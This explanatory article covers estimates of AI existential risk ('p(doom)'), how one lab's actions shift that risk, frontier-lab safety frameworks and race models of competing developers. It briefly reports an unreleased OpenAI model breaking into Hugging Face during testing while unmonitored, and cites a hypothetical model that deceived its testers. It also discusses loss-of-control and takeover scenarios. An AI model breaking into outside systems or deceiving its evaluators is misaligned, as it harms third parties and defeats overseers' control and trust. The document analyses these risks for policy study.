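# How one AI lab's actions can change the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and how to estimate the change

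## What p(doom) measures and how one company can affect it

P(doom) ("probability of doom") is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Members of the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, began using the term in about 2009, partly as a joke. It spread in 2023, when several AI pioneers began to warn publicly of such outcomes, and by September 2026 television interviewers and newspaper columnists were arguing over the estimates.

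People usually quote p(doom) as one number for the whole world. Only a handful of companies, the frontier labs, build AI systems at or near the highest current capability, and what one of them does can raise or lower that number for everyone. Even a lab's own staff disagree about whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous, and one such disagreement made p(doom) famous.

### Coxon's resignation

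On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In the posts, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway.

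Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also wrote that he considers the risk from present models low but fears later systems that arise once AI starts to improve AI. Coxon similarly said on CNN that today's models might do great damage to infrastructure but are not clever enough to cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

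People who resigned from AI labs earlier had given much the same message to far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes this partly to the American public having already turned against data centres. He also cites what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it, whether or not it is true. The size of the post's audience is therefore not evidence that the 10% estimate is correct.

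Some critics saw the episode as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. That weakens the accusation in his case, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

### Why two numbers may not be comparable

Hubinger's estimate is the probability that all humans will be dead within ten years. Many of the figures cited alongside it are for a different outcome or deadline, or lack one of the two.

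People use p(doom) to refer to different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the risk of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to its article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neither phrase requires human extinction, so one person could consistently hold both his 25% and Hubinger's 10%. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts him at 46% in a single list with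 people who were talking about extinction, although its text warns that definitions of doom vary.

Forecasts are much higher when they include less severe events. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of specialists and of people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems forecast the likelihood of an AI-driven event that kills about a billion people. They put it below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

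The period an estimate covers matters as much. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, said in December 2024 that the chance of human extinction within thirty years was 10–20%. In September 2026 the BBC asked him about a chance of extinction above 10%, potentially within a decade. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV reports in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, and thought it very foolish to assume a figure as low as 1%. A month later he again gave 10–20%, this time over the coming decades. Christiano's estimate of September 2026 covers only three years. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control in that time at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

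Some illustrative arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Suppose that the risk were the same every year. Then:

- 10% over ten years would become 27% over thirty.
- 10–20% over thirty years would amount to only 3.5–7% in any one decade.
- 15% over three years would become about 42% over ten.

Most of the people quoted expect the risk to be concentrated around the time AI begins to improve itself, rather than constant from year to year. We therefore don't know how to convert an estimate for one period into an estimate for another, and estimates of 10% and 15% don't necessarily describe similar levels of risk.

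Third, speakers make different assumptions. In November 2026 Christiano said that the odds of an AI takeover, by which he means AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans, would be something like a coin flip if the labs built as fast as they could. That estimate assumes nobody intervenes. La Nouvelle Tribune gives his earlier figure of 15% without that condition, so comparing the two doesn't show that his estimate rose. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, distinguishes the probability of doom from the probability of doom given that superintelligence exists. As an illustration, someone who puts the second at 60% and the chance of superintelligence this century at 10% has a p(doom) of about 6% from that source. A colleague who expects superintelligence sooner but agrees on everything else would give a higher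 figure.

A person's stated p(doom) may also reflect other people's opinions. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, and that he arrived at 10–20% only after accounting for what other people think.

Finally, estimates go out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how, in November, the most worried forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, largely because of a report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, very roughly, AI development there was running twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The article also treats Christiano's fear that a government would be overthrown within six months as an outlier, even within the AI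 safety community.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

Famous individuals are a poor sample of AI researchers. The most cited attempt at a better sample is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in the field. One question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 replies. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. A version of the question with a hundred-year limit produced a mean of 14.4%, so the deadline made little difference. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts reports that four wordings gave similar results, with a median of 10% for one and 5% for the others.

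Some dispute this picture of the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the questions promotes the fear. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers "our survey suggests not". The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because the London team asked what worries researchers, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A person can put 5% on disaster and still worry more about something else.

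Answers also depend on who is asked. When organisers asked attendees at a Harvard event on AI risk nearly the same question, the mean before the event began was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not typical, and the organisers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development to the question.

Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research. Hinton told the Guardian in response that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Harford suspects that trading such figures may be a way to avoid the serious conversation about regulation.

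Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, gives the best reply to these doubts. He argues that p(doom) matters only as far as it affects particular decisions. If a government would do the same thing at any p(doom) from 10% to 90%, it doesn't need a more precise estimate. For a decision about one lab, the useful quantity is how much the lab's action changes p(doom), and this needs its own units.

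### Units for a change in risk

Suppose an action raises the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 21%. This is an absolute increase of one percentage point and a relative increase of 5%. A microdoom is a smaller unit, equal to a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe, so one percentage point is 10,000 microdooms.

Relative changes in risk can be confused with changes in percentage points. "This lab cuts the risk by 10%" could describe a fall from 20% to 18%, which is 20,000 microdooms, or a fall from 20% to 10%, which is 100,000. A change of one percentage point also has the same effect on expected deaths whatever the starting risk. Moving from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, while moving from 50% to 51% raises it by only 2% in relative terms, but if the catastrophe is extinction and the world holds 8 billion people, each adds 80 million expected deaths. On the same illustrative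 assumptions, one microdoom is 8,000 expected deaths.

The starting level does matter when people think of a lab's effect as a proportion of the risk. Two observers might agree that a lab's safety work removes a twentieth of the risk. If one has a p(doom) of 10% and the other 40%, the first would conclude that the work lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and the second by two percentage points.

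### Everyone's risk, one company's gain

A catastrophe that began with any lab's system would harm people who never used it, in countries that had no say in building it, while the revenue from building it sooner goes to the lab. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm that an actor imposes on others and leaves out of its own decision.

A hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a system early, but doing so raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. The expected death toll is 8 million people, including five of the lab's employees. At an assumed $10 million per life, the expected loss is $80 trillion, of which the lab's own share is $50 million. A company that weighed only that $50 million against the $10 billion would release the system with little hesitation, even if all its employees believed the risk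 estimate.

We can't rely on the stock market to correct this either. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors bid them 17% above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls the purchase both perverse and sensible. Shareholders profit if the fears prove exaggerated, and if the fears prove right, no one will be alive to care about the loss.

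A lab that slows down alone bears all the losses from slowing, shares any safety it produces with the entire world, and may hand the lead to a less cautious company. Axios reports in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that labs see a choice between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks losing control. Even a selfish lab therefore has a reason to ask governments for rules that bind every lab. The big labs do ask for such rules, but critics suspect them of wanting regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead.

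One lab can change the world's total risk of catastrophe in several ways. The most direct is through its own systems, which may escape control or help someone build a weapon, or may be safer than what customers would have used instead. A lab also affects its rivals' speed, since they may hurry to match its releases or feel able to slow down when it does. Its conduct and lobbying influence the safety practices that other labs copy and the laws that governments pass. It draws researchers and investors into the field, and they may later take their knowledge or their returns to a competitor. It also helps determine who leads when AI systems become able to improve themselves. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff stay in the race because they believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must reach that point first.

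## Defining the action and what would have happened without it

To say that a lab raised p(doom) is to compare the actual world with one in which the lab did something else. People who make this claim often don't describe that other world, so two of them can agree on every fact about the lab and still disagree about whether it raised the risk.

To assess the claim we need to know what the lab did, what the alternative was, which catastrophe the speaker means and by what date. We can then write the shift, the difference that the action makes to the probability of catastrophe, as:

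> shift = P(catastrophe | do(act)) − P(catastrophe | do(alternative))

P means probability and the vertical bar means "given". If someone thinks the risk is 20.5% with the act and 20% with the alternative, the shift is +0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 microdooms. A negative shift means the act lowered the risk. One person must supply both probabilities, using the same information for each. Otherwise the difference might only reflect that one forecaster is more pessimistic than the other.

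The "do" comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. P(catastrophe | do(act)) is the probability of catastrophe if the lab were made to perform the act, whatever its own reasons, with everything that happened earlier left unchanged. It takes into account the consequences of the act, including how rivals, governments and customers respond. Without the "do", P(catastrophe | act) is the probability of catastrophe in situations where a lab chooses to perform the act. Labs choose some actions because things are already going badly, and in those situations the risk would be high even if the action itself were harmless.

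### Making the claim specific

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announces that Astra is the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A critic who says that releasing Astra raised p(doom) might mean that releasing it in September 2026, instead of keeping it inside the company for another year, raised the probability of human extinction by 2050 by 0.1 percentage points. The 0.1 is invented for illustration, but when the claim is this specific, people can argue about whether the number is too high.

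If the critic objects to OpenAI building Astra at all, the claim also covers what the model might do inside the company. A model can cause harm before it is released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

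The estimate also depends on which catastrophe is meant, and OpenAI uses more than one definition. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, concerns harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that helped criminals shut down hospitals could raise the chance of such events by several percentage points while adding almost nothing to the chance of extinction.

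An act that only delays a catastrophe changes the risk over a short period but not over a long one. Suppose the risk by 2030 is 10% if a lab releases a model now and 4% if it waits, while the risk by 2050 is 20% either way. The shift from releasing now is +6 percentage points by 2030 and zero by 2050. An estimate that used only the later date would miss the delay, which would still matter a lot to the people who lived longer because of it.

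### Causal effect and news

An act has a causal effect if it changes the risk, and is news if it only changes what observers believe about the risk. Either can change a person's p(doom), so someone whose estimate rises after a lab acts may wrongly blame the lab for the whole rise.

Suppose an observer has a p(doom) of 20% when a lab publishes test results showing that its new model deceived the testers. Suppose also that such results are 1.2 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and that publishing them has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies these odds by 1.2. The new odds are 1.2 to 4, a probability of 1.2/5.2, or about 23%. The observer's p(doom) has risen by about three percentage points, but the shift from publishing the results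 is zero.

Before news arrives, the observer should expect no change, on average, in their estimate of the risk, whereas a harmful act raises the risk even when everyone expected it. Suppose the results appear 60% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 50% of the time if it isn't, which is again a ratio of 1.2. Starting from 20%, the observer has a 52% chance of seeing the results and moving to 23.1%, and a 48% chance of not seeing them and moving to 16.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20%.

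An action can lower the risk of catastrophe even as news of it raises people's p(doom). Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and put its largest planned run on hold. This news could reasonably make outsiders more worried, because companies rarely give up training time without a reason, yet the pause may well have lowered the risk. If people's p(doom) rose that week, anyone who judged the pause by that rise would conclude that pausing is dangerous.

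Some acts both reveal information about the risk and change it. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed people who hadn't known how worried the staff were, and it may also have changed the risk if the attention it received made new laws more likely. Conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming some event happens, also tend to mix what the event reveals about the risk with how it changes the risk.

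### Whether someone else would have founded OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit lab. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, later wrote that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought nothing else the people involved had done with their lives mattered by comparison. He objected mainly because he thought the people working on advanced AI had begun to cooperate, and that OpenAI's arrival ended this by turning attention to who would own the technology.

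Some reply that there was little cooperation to destroy. Countries have cooperated to some extent on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, but cooperation on AI looked harder because a small team could enter the field cheaply, the winner might gain an enormous advantage, and the technology was changing fast.

Others reply that Google would have made the same advances anyway. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, then the best-known lab trying to build human-level AI, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Altman made a version of this argument in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

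The disagreement is about replaceability, meaning the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing anyway, and how soon. The numbers below are invented, with p(doom) set at 20% in the actual world, where OpenAI exists.

| What happens without OpenAI | Risk in that world | Shift from founding OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever takes its place | 15% | +5 points |
| A similar company takes its place two years later | 19% | +1 point |
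| A less careful company takes its place at once | 22% | −2 points |

Yudkowsky's verdict makes most sense if nobody would have taken OpenAI's place. Altman could argue that the founding made the world safer only if the replacement would have been less careful. If the replacement would have come two years later, the effect on safety depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Safety researchers might have used it to make progress that they now have to make in a hurry. But computer chips would have kept improving, so AI might have advanced faster once someone did start, cancelling part of the delay.

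Nobody knows which of these worlds we would have got, so an estimate has to weight them by their probabilities. Probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, in the order of the table, give a shift of 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.5 points. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the less careful company to "nobody" raises the shift to 1.2 points. Two people who agree on every risk in the table could therefore still give estimates of the founding's effect that differ by more than a factor of two.

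Yudkowsky also has an answer to the argument about Google, which is that Google could have replaced OpenAI's research without replacing its effect on cooperation. We have to judge replaceability separately for each effect of an act. Several groups were close enough to OpenAI's early research to have done something similar, but it is less obvious that anyone else would have started a well-funded lab to keep Google from winning.

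It is also hard to establish that a replacement would have been less careful, because a lab's carefulness can change. OpenAI's defenders used to point to its explicit commitment to safety and the leading safety researchers it had hired, and to argue that people who build advanced systems can test safety ideas that others can only discuss. By 2021 many of those researchers had left, including Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano. A fair comparison between OpenAI and its replacement has to cover the whole period, not just their first few years. It also has to include Anthropic's effect on the risk, which is partly a result of OpenAI's founding because Anthropic might not exist without OpenAI.

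The causes may go back further than the founders. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeated a suggestion by the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen that concern about AI risk had helped bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right. If Nielsen was right, some of the people who warned about the danger also made it worse, but this wouldn't reduce the shift attributed to the founders. When an outcome needed two acts, undoing either one would have prevented it, so the full shift is attributed to each act. The shifts attributed to different people therefore don't have to add up to the total.

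Replaceability also applies to a lab's beneficial work. A lab that excuses a release because a rival would soon have made the same one should discount the benefits of its safety research in the same way, because a rival might have done that research too.

### Marginal and absolute risk

When a company decides whether to release a model, the dispute over what would happen without the release usually becomes a dispute over which baseline to measure risk against. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what already exists, while absolute risk is the total risk of harm from the model, regardless of how many similar models are already available.

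*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the marginal view to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model only copies capabilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, it adds minimal risk. Under the framework, releases that match the best closed models need standardised evaluations, while those well below that level need only lighter measures. According to the paper, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available, and a comparison on the day of release isn't enough to determine how much harm will follow. Users can weaken a model's protections by training it further, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get round the safeguards. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

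Marginal risk is the right measure of what would change if one company held back one model and everything else stayed the same. But the baseline moves, and a model that matches the frontier in January may be well below it by December. A new model of the same ability would then need only the lighter measures, although it would be just as useful to a terrorist as the January model.

A fixed baseline avoids this. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. No later release can move that baseline. But the framework also uses a moving baseline to judge safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of the company's leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk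 from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, so rivals' releases can affect how much protection the model needs.

In established risk management, an organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that new safety practices at AI companies do not fully match these established processes and may even undermine them. Their warning is general, but a risk limit that a company can change whenever a rival releases something seems to be an example of such a practice.

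### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI made the connection to rivals explicit in April 2025, in a part of its framework headed "Marginal risk". The clause applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

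- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Safeguards have downsides, such as a model refusing to answer a biologist's harmless question. If everyone can already get dangerous answers elsewhere, refusing to give them may achieve very little. A company that has to announce a change is also easier to hold to account than one that relaxes its standards quietly.

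But the requirement to stay more protective than the other company is weak, because the least careful company sets the level. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. The main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is therefore its own judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

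Safeguards on one system can still reduce risk when another system's are weak. Suppose an attacker tries each system once, and the rival's safeguards block 50% of attempts. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, weakening OpenAI's from blocking 99% of attempts to blocking 51% raises the attacker's chance of success from 50.5% to 74.5%. If OpenAI's safeguards fail only on requests that the rival's would also let through, the attacker's chance is 50% in both cases, so weakening them does no harm. The merit of the clause in a given case depends largely on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. The clause also doesn't provide for restoring OpenAI's safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

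Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about the level of assurance. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has tied its caution to its rivals. In February 2026 it made its willingness to pause depend on how far ahead of them it is.

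The clause seems to have stayed in force through at least the summer of 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quoted it in December 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework's rule for accepting risk refers to OpenAI's own risk tiers and safety margins and does not mention rivals, but the new framework operates alongside the old one and does not replace it.

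On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later it still judged Astra under the existing version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, gives an updated account of the company's safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement for the *Preparedness Framework* by that date, so we don't know whether the clause will survive.

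### How small additions accumulate

Suppose, again with purely illustrative numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and five labs are each about to release a model that adds one percentage point. Every lab has a rule against releasing anything that adds more than two points to the existing risk.

The first release raises the risk from 10% to 11%. The next lab compares releasing its model with a world where the risk is already 11%, finds that its model adds one point, and releases it. After all five labs have done this, the risk is 15%. Each lab has followed its rule and can truthfully say that its model made little difference, so none looks responsible, even though together they have increased the risk by half.

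If the labs had all measured from the original 10%, with the same two-point limit, the third release would have broken the rule and the risk would have stopped at 12%. But the labs that move first would use up the allowance, and a later lab would have to hold back even if its model were the safest of the five.

Marginal comparisons work even less well when the models overlap. Imagine that any one of the five would raise the risk from 10% to 15% by making some dangerous ability available to everyone, and that the other four would then add no further risk. If we take away any single lab, the risk is still 15%, so each lab's own shift is zero, given what the others do. Yet the five together raise the risk by five points. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person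 makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit concluded that we must consider the effects of what people do together as well as the effects of each person's act.

The formula for the shift can handle this if we define the act as a joint one. If the act is "all five labs release" and the alternative is "none of them does", the shift is five points in both examples. A lab deciding whether to hold back alone needs its own shift, which is one point in the first example and zero in the second. A government deciding whether to bind every lab needs the joint shift. The staff of each lab could therefore be right that their own restraint would achieve little, even though a rule for all of them would achieve a great deal.

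Both examples assume that the other four labs would behave the same way whatever the fifth did. If an early release leads rivals to hurry, the release also causes some of the risk from their models, and the lab changes the overall risk by more than one point.

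## Calculating the effect on competition with race models

A race model is a mathematical model of developers who trade safety for speed because they benefit from finishing first. We can use one to calculate how rivals would respond if a lab slowed down, joined the race or published its research. The results depend on what the modeller assumes each developer wants, so it helps to examine those assumptions first.

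### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early race model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but as µ shrinks, a team can more easily win by choosing a lower safety level.

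A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI is safe with probability s and the team gains e from being the one that built it. The benefit is therefore εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it comes to ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the benefit equals the cost:

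> s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose full safety and the risk is zero. If there are two teams and e and µ are both 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1 they give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
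|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, and, more surprisingly, so does knowing about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can only win by taking risks with safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team has to cut its safety until competing is no longer worthwhile for the second team, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

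An extra team can also lower the risk, but only if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Founding a lab adds a team to the race. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and µ and e are both 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, even though the new team is as careful as the others. But teams in the model choose a safety level only once, and then the race ends. They cannot slow down and use the time to learn how to make AI safe, which is the main thing people want a cautious lab to do.

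### The value of a month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time to the model. Labs choose how fast to go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the takeoff takes 18 months. The safety share is fixed, so a lab slows down by moving compute from capability research to serving customers.

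A large cut in research causes a fairly small delay. Installed compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage. Quadrupling the compute for research also only doubles its pace. If x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, the length T of the takeoff in months follows from:

> 2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

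Halving research from 50% to 25% makes the right-hand side about 3.59, so the takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18.

The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, if it hasn't already. In this model the catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The hazard has two sources:

- State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up with every month.
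- Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and builds up with every gain in capability.

Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual 5% multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. The cumulative hazard H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

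An extra month of delay gives researchers time to learn things that make every later model safer, but it also means another month of living with dangerous models. At full speed, Gan puts the benefit at 10.8% and the harm at 2.6%, where 1% means 0.01 of cumulative hazard. The net benefit, calculated from unrounded figures, is 8.3%, which Gan calls the value of a month, V. If every lab took one more month, H would fall by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72.8%, a reduction of roughly 22,000 microdooms.

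This part of the model matters more than any detail of the competition. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, V would be negative, and neither a lab nor a regulator in the model would want to slow down. People who doubt that a slower lab makes the world safer often doubt that anyone would use the extra time to learn something that makes later systems safe.

### A racing lab's hurdle

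A lab's hurdle is how much one more month must reduce the hazard for the lab to accept the delay. To calculate it, we need to know what the lab gains from speed.

Each lab in the model has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business and the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. With κ = 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a lab that arrives a year before both of its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

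Let N be the number of labs and r the monthly discount rate, which is how much less a lab values money that comes a month later. Let π be the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). We can then compare the cost and the gain when one of N evenly matched labs arrives a month sooner, each as a proportion of that lab's expected payoff.

1. **The cost.** The lab's own hazard rises by V, but its systems produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard. The payoff falls by V/N.
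2. **The gain.** The lab receives its money a month sooner, which is worth r. Its chance of winning also rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). The prize is Nπ times the lab's expected value, so the better chance is worth κ(N − 1)π/N.
3. **The balance.** In equilibrium V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

> V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

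Under a common rule that binds every lab, one of them will win the prize whatever their shared speed, so together they gain only r from arriving a month sooner. They also bear all the extra hazard. Their joint hurdle is therefore 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of a racing lab's. If one more month would cut the hazard by 5%, the three labs would jointly want to take it, but none would take it alone.

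Under the best common rule, labs nearly halt capability research, putting only 0.06% of their compute into it. The takeoff then lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. Even entirely selfish owners would prefer this rule to the race, because it maximises the labs' own profits even when no weight is given to anyone else's life. If the rule can delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version allows labs to put 7.7% of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 47%.

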